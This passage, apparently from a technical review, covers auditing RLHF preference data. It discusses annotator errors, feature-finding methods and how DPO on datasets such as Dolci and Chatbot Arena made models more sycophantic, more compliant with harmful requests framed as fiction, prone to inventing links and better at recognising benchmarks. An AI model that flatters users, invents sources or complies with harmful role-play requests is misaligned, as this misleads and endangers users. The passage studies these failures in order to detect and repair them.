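Suppose careful annotators would prefer a correction to agreement in 60% of comparisons, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, either at random or always in favour of agreement.

| Labels | Share favouring agreement | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
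| No errors | 40% | −0.41 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 random errors | 44% | −0.24 | 16% | 7% |
| 20 errors in favour of agreement | 60% | +0.41 | 27% | 65% |

Training still reduces agreement when the label errors are random, but more slowly. The same number of systematic errors causes training to increase agreement, and optimising harder makes the result much worse.

Confident wording can produce systematic label errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in ordinary answers, more in assertive ones and fewer in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary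 ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier part of the study, some pairs contained an answer to a completely different prompt, and annotators rated it below the proper answer over 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their overall impression of an answer apparently influenced their judgement of its facts. Splitting the annotation task into separate questions, as Coyne recommends, may therefore not remove the bias.

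Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score, at 0.68. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher scores. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis when they checked the facts, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Still, an auditor has good reason to check whether annotators chose confident falsehoods over cautious but correct answers.

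Length-based errors allow a more controlled comparison. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or to favour shorter answers. Once length-based flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, which is designed to resist noisy labels, ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. The paper's own method lost accuracy more gradually and remained the most accurate. Because the errors were artificial, the experiment shows how a length bias affects training, but it does not measure how strongly human annotators favour one length over another.

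Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a vision-language model to compare attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart. About 46% of the model's labels were wrong, but the system trained on them still learned the task. When the same share of labels was flipped at random, training failed completely. The reward learned from the model's labels was still right in most situations, presumably because many of the errors fell where they did little harm. An auditor therefore needs to know both how many errors there are and whether they favour the failure under study.

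Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct a systematic error. In the table's last row, 100 labels would usually put the share favouring agreement within ten points of 60%, and 10,000 labels would put it within one point. Both estimates centre on 60%, but the share would be 40% with careful annotators. Taking majority votes would push the recorded share even higher. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same annotators won't reveal the problem either, because a model that has learned their bias will predict those labels well.

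### Checks that distinguish the two kinds

Questions with known answers measure errors directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends mixing in a few dozen to a hundred pairs that have a clear right answer and look like the rest of the work. To find such pairs, experts can check those on which a reward model is very certain. In a test with 90 annotators, people who got every such question right labelled the other pairs more accurately than people who missed any. The difference was smaller between people who passed and people who failed obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option".

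Questions selected with the reward model mainly catch carelessness. If the model has the same bias towards confident answers as the annotators, it will select few pairs in which the confident answer is wrong. The auditor should write two extra sets of questions, one in which the right answer is more assertive than the wrong one and one in which it is more cautious. Annotators who get 5% wrong in the first set and 35% in the second have the same overall error rate as those who get 20% wrong in both, but they have a strong bias towards assertive wording, while the others show none. Fifty independent labels per set are enough to detect a difference that large.

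Expert relabelling can check labels on ordinary pairs, which have no known answer, but it is an expensive way to judge each annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled annotators who read some pairs carefully and guess on the rest. Even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four datasets, because so many pairs were close calls. The researchers favour repeat labels, which usually give a reliable result from fewer checks. But an annotator who always picks the confident answer will pick it both times, so repeat labels miss this systematic error.

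An auditor can check a dataset, rather than each annotator, by having experts relabel one sample drawn from everyone's work without seeing the original labels. The auditor should then compare the error rates in each direction, not just the number of errors. Suppose the experts prefer correction in 220 of 300 pairs and agreement in the other 80. If annotators made random errors 20% of the time, they would wrongly favour agreement in 44 pairs and correction in only 16, which could easily be mistaken for a bias. If all 60 errors favoured agreement, the error rates would be 27% and zero, which would be strong evidence of a systematic error. The experts need time to check facts, or they may make the same mistakes as the annotators.

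Automatic methods can help choose pairs for relabelling, but only a little. Cho and colleagues' method is designed to give less weight to pairs it treats as unreliable. When 20% of all labels were flipped, 30.1% of those in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped. An expert who checked only those pairs would find errors about 1.5 times as often as in a random sample.

Pairs that differ in one property show how much that property influences the choice. An auditor can write a correct and an incorrect answer, each in an assertive and a cautious version that share the same facts and length. Suppose the correct answer wins 73% of the time when the tone is the same, and the assertive version wins 62% of the time when the facts are the same. These figures correspond to reward gaps of 1 and 0.49. If the effects add up, an assertive incorrect answer should beat a cautious correct one about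 38% of the time, compared with 27% when the tone is the same. The auditor should edit the answers by hand, because instructing a model to change the tone can change other properties too. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, asking for caution raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Reversing the order of the answers reveals a preference for one side of the screen. Suppose annotators would choose the agreeing answer in 27% of pairs, but on 20% of pairs they click the left answer without reading. If the interface shuffles the sides, the recorded share rises to 32%, the same as with random errors. If the agreeing answer is always on the left, the share rises to 42%. An auditor should ask whether the interface shuffled the answers and check the records.

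An annotator's error rate can also change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image annotator who was nearly perfect for about 120 items and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed eight of ten attention checks but became less accurate in the second half of the session, before partly recovering. An auditor of preference data can check for this by plotting errors on the known-answer questions against their position in the session.

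Long runs of the same label are another warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the later batches, while agreement between the three annotators fell. In preference work, the equivalent would be annotators increasingly clicking the same side several times in a row.

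Random item order makes these trends easier to interpret. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages in research papers as annoying or not. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One annotator used the "annoying" label more often in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, this shift affected all groups of papers alike, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than the overall rate. If all safety prompts come at the end of a session, an auditor can't separate the effect of the topic from that of tiredness.

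### Whether stress changes what annotators prefer

Working conditions could also produce systematic errors that many annotators share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under sustained stress may come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice. They call a lasting change in an annotator's condition a rater state shift. Annotators at the same vendor might shift together because they see similar material and work under similar pressure.

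If a share f of labels comes from people in this state, and the state shifts their preference by δ, the overall preference moves by f · δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 points, a 50/50 preference becomes 53/47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. A comforting style that starts in 20% of answers would then appear in 22% at β = 1 and 31% at β = 5.

Correlation between annotators doesn't change this average effect, but it makes the effect harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. An auditor who treats all 1,000 as independent will be far too confident in the result.

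An auditor with access to company records could test this proposal. If stress carries over from other work, the preference for comfort should depend on an annotator's earlier assignments, such as reviewing violent content. If the stress comes from the preference task itself, the preference for comfort should grow during a session as the annotator sees more distressing prompts. Label patterns that stay stable over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes in instructions, would count against the proposal.

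Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress has changed any preference labels. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the values for f, δ and the correlation are only illustrative. Their planned pilot compares three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on 200 prompts to test whether their measures of comforting language work. It can't test the effect of stress on annotators, partly because GPT-4o rather than people judged the newly generated answers used for DPO. A proper test would need records of what each annotator had worked on before each label, or a controlled experiment, which the researchers note would require ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

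## Finding what the labels reward before training on them

An auditor can test only for biases they have thought of, such as a bias towards confident or comforting answers, and preference data can reward habits that nobody would think to check. One widely used dataset rewards flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions. Several methods therefore start by listing how chosen and rejected answers differ for each type of prompt, and treat each difference as a prediction about the trained model. For example, if the chosen answers to medical questions contain more web links than the rejected ones, the prediction is that the trained model will add more links to its medical answers. The auditor can then read the pairs responsible before training begins.

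### Regression on measured features

The simplest method is the one Sharma and colleagues used with their 23 features. The auditor measures each property in both answers and fits a logistic regression to the labels:

P(A beats B) = σ( a + b · z + c · ℓ )

Here z is the difference in some feature between the two answers, ℓ is their difference in length, and a accounts for any preference for one side of the screen. The coefficients b and c are in log-odds, the same units as the reward gap.

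Controlling for length can change the result a lot. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer has a bulleted list and the other doesn't, and the answer with the list wins 600 times. In 800 pairs the answer with the list is longer, and it wins 65% of those. In the other 200 it is shorter, and it wins 40%. If z and ℓ are each coded as 1 or −1, the regression gives b = 0.11 for lists and c = 0.51 for length. Between answers of equal length, the one with the list would win only 53% of the time.

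An auditor who wants to repair the data needs these separate coefficients, because they show that annotators mostly rewarded length. The plain 60% is a better guide to how often the trained model will write lists, because a model that learns to write longer answers will also write more lists if its long answers tend to contain them.

### Principles proposed by a language model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to generate candidate features with a language model. The method starts from the choices in the preference data and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce them, reversing Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles.

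A language model first reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain the labels. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests those on the data and discards the ones that do badly. The final score is the share of pairs on which a language model following the remaining principles makes the same choice as the original annotators. A model without any principles would probably match many of the choices too, so an auditor should also run the same model without them and report the difference.

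*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a version that also revises inaccurate principles. The language model is given comparisons that a principle predicts incorrectly and others that it predicts correctly, and it adds a condition or an exception. "Select the response that is longer" might become "Select the response that is longer, unless the user asks for a single fact". Such conditions help an auditor see which types of prompt a preference applies to. But with enough exceptions a principle can fit any set of pairs, including the annotators' mistakes, so the final test should use pairs that were not used in the revision.

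*Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces an open-source toolkit for measuring personality traits in both datasets and models. The paper examines which traits MultiPref, PRISM and Chatbot Arena encourage, then compares models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Because the toolkit measures the same traits in datasets and models, an auditor can check whether a trait that the labels favoured became more common after training.

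### Reward scores before and after training

Preference labels affect a model trained with reinforcement learning only through the reward model, which may have learned something other than what the labels reward. *SEAL* (2024) therefore compares labelled features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, with a reward model's scores before and after training on the preference data. Suppose eloquent answers score 0.6 points above plain ones before training and 0.9 points above them afterwards. The data then added only 0.3 points to the gap, and replacing the labels would leave most of the preference for eloquence in place.

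The method also looks for causes of what the paper calls alignment resistance, where the reward model still disagrees with the human labels after training on them. A third check repeats the measurement on a slightly altered dataset to test whether the features' effects are stable. All of this requires training a reward model, which takes much less compute than training the language model, but someone still has to choose the features.

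### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder can find features without such a list. A language model represents each token it reads as thousands of numbers, called activations. A concept such as politeness usually involves many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts, so a person would learn very little by looking at them one at a time.

The autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives the usual first step:

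f = ReLU( W · x + c )

Here x is the original list, f is the longer one, W and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A second step rebuilds x from f. Training favours rebuilding x accurately while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and many features match something recognisable, such as an apology, a line of computer code or a question about religion.

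Because nobody chooses these concepts in advance, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. The description may be wrong or too narrow, so it needs checking against other texts.

### What human labels reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to seven preference datasets, concentrating on five with human choices. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.

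GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strongly active. A smaller model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature's activity better than chance. They then fitted a regression like the one above for each feature, controlling for length.

The first two steps don't use labels, so a developer can find out what a dataset can measure before paying for labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in content.

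The last step shows what annotators preferred. The change in win rate in the table is the predicted win rate of the answer that shows more of the feature minus the other answer's. A value of −14 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature is predicted to win roughly 43% of the time.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
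| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
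| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The Arena result on refusals is the most worrying. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the second answer. A drop of 31 points corresponds to a reward gap of about −0.64. If that average held for harmful requests, a model that refused 90% of them would refuse 83% after training at β = 1 and 27% at β = 5. Voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

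HH-RLHF labels reward the opposite behavior on harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences. The datasets also differ on flippant jokes, which raise the win rate on Arena and Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF.

Hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain the sustainability result, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF annotators who wanted a useful answer chose against hedging, and a model could learn never to express uncertainty.

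These features account for a good part of the labels. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, predictions from the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly picked inactive features.

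The method is weakest on factual errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because an embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Two answers that give different dates for the same battle would give the autoencoder almost identical inputs. An auditor who wants to know whether labels reward falsehoods still needs people or programs to check the facts.

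### Relabelling the worst pairs

Developers can also use a feature to find the pairs in which it is strongest and correct only those. Movva and colleagues took the Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected labels, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data. The model trained on the original labels had learned to prefer unsafe answers and scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Swapping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%, with no clear change on the rest of the benchmark.

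That is a large effect for such a simple repair, but no one trained a language model on the corrected rewards, and even the improved reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swap also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers'. That is easy to defend when a user asks for help with a crime and harder when the request is for a love scene between consenting adults, so developers should publish the rule they use to decide what to swap.

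Annotators in Community Alignment divided most clearly over paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on that feature improved predictions of their other choices by about one percentage point.

### Predicting what DPO will change

Movva and colleagues did not test whether their features predict the behaviour of a trained language model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test using Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3.

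Dolci's labels were produced automatically, without human annotators. About half of its 260,000 pairs set an answer from Qwen3 32B against one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. In nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those of 23 open models. The last 10,000 pairs are longer conversations whose final answers, according to *Olmo 3*, came from one stronger and one weaker model. The results are therefore evidence about how preference data shape a model, but only indirect evidence about human annotators.

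Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's supervised examples and then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of that SFT model. The features thus describe concepts that the model in training already represents, whereas Movva and colleagues had used a separate embedding model. The version of the method that covers the whole dataset has six steps:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the SFT model, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
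2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, such as one for a particular religious subject.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 subjects according to the features active in either answer, without using the labels.
4. For each pair and each group of features, count the features active only in the chosen answer, subtract those active only in the rejected answer, and divide by the size of the group. A feature counts as active if it appears on more than 1% of the answer's tokens.
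5. Average this score over the pairs on one subject, and subtract the average over all other pairs.
6. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data, and keep a finding only if it has the same sign in both.

Suppose a group contains ten features linked to refusals. In one pair, six of them activate only on the rejected answer and one activates only on the chosen answer, so the pair scores (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If pairs about crime fiction average −0.30 and all other pairs average −0.02, the difference is −0.28, and the labels favour answers that don't refuse in crime fiction.

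The third step ignores the labels because using them to sort the pairs would group those with losing refusals together, and the later finding that refusals lose in that group would be circular. Longer answers activate more features, so if chosen answers tend to be longer, almost every feature will look slightly favoured. The subtraction in the fifth step removes this general tilt by comparing one subject with all the others.

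A finding can easily pass the split-half check by chance. The 814 groups of features and 512 subjects give about 417,000 combinations, and roughly half of these would have the same sign in both halves even if the labels had nothing to do with the features. Ranking by the smaller of the two effects gives more protection, because a chance finding is rarely large in both halves. The halves also come from the same dataset, so a finding that passes may still not hold in other data.

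A second version starts by grouping the features active in prompts. It then selects the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly and compares their chosen and rejected answers with those in the remaining pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. The two could look the same in a single average over the whole dataset.

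### How accurate the predictions were

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the SFT model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes for features across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) and 58% for features tied to a type of prompt (R² = 0.58). The researchers expected the second figure to be lower because many of these prompt types each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

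An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from the dataset the model was trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to new kinds of question. The same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any change it can't represent. A few large shifts, for instance in formatting, could also produce a high R² even if the predictions for rarer behaviours were poor. The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it shows what the preference stage added but nothing about the base model.

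Goodfire, the company behind this work, has a commercial interest in it. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the same research as part of Silico, a platform it offers to developers. No independent team appears to have repeated the prediction test. The paper also describes the autoencoder in two different ways. One description uses activations from layer 24 of the model and the other uses layer 20, and they list partly different training texts. Anyone trying to reproduce the 0.9 will have to find out which description is right.

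### What the method found in Dolci

Dolci rewards compliance with some harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction. In one pair, the prompt describes an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer who can supply a substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model did worse on standard tests of harmful requests. When a user asked for details of an illegal gun modification for a thriller, the SFT model refused and suggested an alternative, while the DPO model mostly complied, with disclaimers.

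The same decline appeared in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which had trained on the Tülu 3 preference data instead of Dolci. All four also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which is an improvement. The preference stage seems to have made the models more compliant in general. One possible reason is that when the small Qwen model refuses a request and the large one answers it, Dolci labels the answer as chosen, whatever the request was.

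The prompt-based version found narrower habits, and all of these became more common after DPO:

- **Invented links.** The trained model added many more web links to its answers on sensitive topics, such as requests for support resources. When the researchers inspected the links by hand, almost all of them were made up.
- **Flattery about physics.** The trained model praised users who sent profound-sounding nonsense about physics, where the SFT model had replied neutrally. On a set of general sycophancy tests, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed the result only slightly.
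- **Odd fan fiction.** One group of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene in detail and the rejected ones declined.
- **Knowledge of tests.** The trained model became better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which makes its benchmark scores harder to trust.

An auditor has to read the pairs as well as the descriptions, because a feature like "contains more links" sounds like an improvement but doesn't distinguish real addresses from invented ones.

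### Repairing the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues tried four repairs, all based on a score s for how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait. Filtering removes the pairs or words in which the trait appears. Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r − λ · s, a penalty similar to the one Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophantic answers. During training, activation steering shifts the model's activations towards the trait, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show it. The developer removes the steering or the instruction afterwards.

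It may seem odd to suppress a habit by encouraging it. The reason is that DPO changes the model less on pairs that it already ranks correctly. The researchers write one version of the loss as

loss = −log σ( m + λ · [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] )

where m is the margin from the ordinary DPO loss. At the start of training m is zero, and a pair moves the weights with a strength of σ(0) = 0.5. If the chosen answer shows much more of the trait and the added term is 2, the strength falls to σ(−2) = 0.12. The trait already explains the label, so the model has less reason to learn it.

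The researchers tested the repairs on a fault they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised examples to mention goblins, and added about 13,700 preference pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four repairs cut the rate substantially. They also worked on planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict, although removing individual words worked less reliably on these traits because a cheerful tone, for example, isn't confined to a few words.

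Goodfire's published goblin experiment supports the claim that the method can fix a fault, but not that it can find one, although Goodfire presents it as proof of both. To build the goblin score, the researchers generated a separate set of answers with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. In a test of discovery, someone else would plant the trait, and the auditors would have to find it without being told what it was.

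Attempts to repair the faults already in Dolci had mixed results. For harmful requests, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals without also raising refusals of harmless requests. Increasing its λ can make a model refuse more often than the SFT model did, whereas filtering can only stop the model from learning to comply. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help with harmful requests. The best repair for each of the four narrow habits lowered its average rate, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and Goodfire describes even that as partial.

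Related traits were hard to separate. When the researchers targeted bold text, the model usually also wrote fewer tables and emojis. Sparse autoencoder scores were more precise than those from other detectors, but using them reduced the targeted trait less, probably because "bold text" was split across several features. In the fan fiction case, filtering the preference pairs removed only part of the increase. The supervised data contained a much larger group of similar stories, so the model had already learned to write them, and other preference pairs may have reinforced this.

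### What a feature list can miss

A second study of Dolci shows that a list of what the labels reward can look harmless and still mislead. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by researchers at Stanford and Columbia, found that when the user objected to a correct answer, OLMo 3 7B gave it up 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet when a language model judged all the preference pairs, it found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. In pairs where only one answer accepted a false claim by the user, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

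An auditor with these figures would have predicted less sycophancy, but training produced much more. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found few clear examples of sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics questions, and their general tests showed little change. Those tests differ from repeated pushback on a factual answer, and the models differ too, so the findings are compatible. But the conclusion that the flattery was only about physics rests on one set of tests.

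The signal also seems to have been spread thinly across the data. The Stanford and Columbia team removed up to 60,000 pairs that a related method had identified as responsible, but sycophancy hardly fell. That method compares activations before and after training. One of its two developers also worked on *Anatomy of Post-Training*. In its original test, removing 30,000 pairs reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. So this kind of search can work when a behaviour comes from a limited set of examples, but can fail when nearly every pair contributes a little.

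The methods also have inherent gaps. An autoencoder trained on the SFT model's activations may have no feature for a concept that the model barely represents, or may split it across features too weak to stand out. If both answers in every pair share a fault, comparing them won't reveal it. Predicting the size of a change is also harder than predicting its direction. A researcher with a feature list would have predicted that Geng and colleagues' DPO model would write more headings, but probably not that it would write 81 per answer.

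For sycophancy in Dolci, the models that wrote the answers were a better guide to the effects of training than the answers themselves. Qwen3 32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The Stanford and Columbia team trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the results. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as chosen, the trained model gave way only 0.6% of the time.

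An auditor can run this check without training a model by putting the same test questions to the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. If many models supplied the answers, they can weight each model's rate by how often its answers won or lost. The researchers did this for the half of Dolci that GPT-4.1 judged, and the result fitted the same pattern. Nobody has reported the same test on human-labelled pairs, where annotators can favour a trait in one conversation and reject it in the next.

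## Comparing the base and trained models on equal terms

To check a forecast made from preference pairs, an auditor has to measure the same failure in the base model and the trained model. Giving both models the same prompt sets them different tasks, because a trained model answers the question and a base model only continues the text. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four common results: the base model repeats the question, adds new questions, adds background without answering, or gives an incoherent or unhelpful answer. How often this happens depends on the model family. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that Llama-3 base models often looped or echoed the prompt, while Qwen3 base models wrote orderly lists.

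### One question in three formats

The question about which part of the Great Wall is easiest to spot from the Moon can reach a base model in several forms. A bare prompt contains only the question. A chat transcript introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, gives the question as the user's line and leaves the assistant's line empty. A prompt with worked examples puts three other questions and their answers before it. These are invented results for 100 samples in each format:

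| Format | Accepts the myth | Corrects it | Unreadable | Myth rate among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 26 | 12 | 62 | 68% |
| Chat transcript | 32 | 48 | 20 | 40% |
| Three worked examples | 18 | 78 | 4 | 19% |

Suppose the trained model gives 100 readable answers and accepts the myth in 15 of them. Training then cut the failure rate by 53 percentage points if the auditor compares this result with the base model's readable answers to the bare prompt, but by only 4 points if the auditor compares it with the base model's answers to the prompt with worked examples.

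Leaving out the unreadable samples is risky because the base model may answer mainly when it has a familiar falsehood to repeat. If every sample had contained an answer, the myth rate could have been anywhere from 26% to 88% with the bare prompt, and from 18% to 22% with the three worked examples. But worked examples can also change the behaviour under test. The base model may copy an example that corrects a user's mistake, or go along with a false premise if all three examples do.

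*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how much a small change in prompt format can matter. The study compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on predicting about 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining. Each prompt ended with a half-finished data record, and the researchers measured the probability of each possible decision as the next token. Base models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions in this format, but less than 10% when the prompt ended in ordinary text.

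The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons when each model used its own format. It still won about five times as often as it lost when both models used the same format, whether that was plain text or the trained model's chat format, so the format can't explain the base models' lead. The trained models were better at predicting one-off games and choices between lotteries, so the lead depends on the task. The researchers dropped any pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, so the results cover only models that could handle the format.

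### How far worked examples can take a base model

Lin and colleagues tested how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt alone could produce. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three carefully written examples before the question. Each example answer opens warmly, goes through its points in order and ends with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the model's answers from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful requests.

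| Llama 2 7B | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain worked examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Chat version, trained with RLHF | 4.47 | 5.00 |

With stronger base models, URIAL beat the official assistant versions, scoring 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama 2 70B and 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B. The base models evidently had most of the knowledge needed for these answers.

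Auditors should be careful with the safety column, because URIAL's prompt asks for harmless answers and one of its examples responds to a question about torturing a friend with ethical advice. A harmful-answer rate measured with this prompt is the rate for a base model that has been told to be safe. An auditor who used that rate as the baseline would conclude that preference training had barely changed anything. A prompt for measuring harmful answers should use examples that teach the format without showing the model how to handle harmful requests.

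Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the chat model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given everything before it. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed most in greetings, connecting words and refusal wording, which the researchers take as evidence that such training mainly teaches style.

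That conclusion is too strong because the base model saw the chat model's text at every step. The test shows how the base model would continue such an answer, not whether it would have started one. Even with 77.7% agreement per token, two models would agree on ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time if the agreements were independent. A single early word such as "sorry" can also determine whether the user gets instructions or a refusal.

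Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which scores answers to questions and their follow-ups out of 10. With URIAL, the GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first questions and 5.04 on the follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the released GPT-4. Most of the other models also had a modest gap on the first questions and a larger one on the follow-ups.

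Part of the second gap came from the prompt, because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its instruction-tuned version. In sycophancy tests where the user objects to an answer, a base model may seem willing to give way partly because it has difficulty with a second turn, so those tests need worked examples with a second turn too.

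Adding randomly picked high-quality examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30, but three well-chosen additions to URIAL raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81. The tuned version scored 8.27. Shifting the example answers so that each one followed the wrong question lowered the score to 2.13. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models were better than their base versions at detecting illicit promotion, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt.

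Sampling settings can matter as much as examples. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, evaluations gave base models worked examples because these models can't handle a question on its own. Yet Zhao and colleagues got a first-turn score of 6.61 from the Mistral 7B base model without any examples, compared with 7.00 for URIAL, by always picking the most likely token and penalising repetition. More random sampling lowered the base model's score sharply but hardly affected the tuned model's.

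### Whether base models are worth testing

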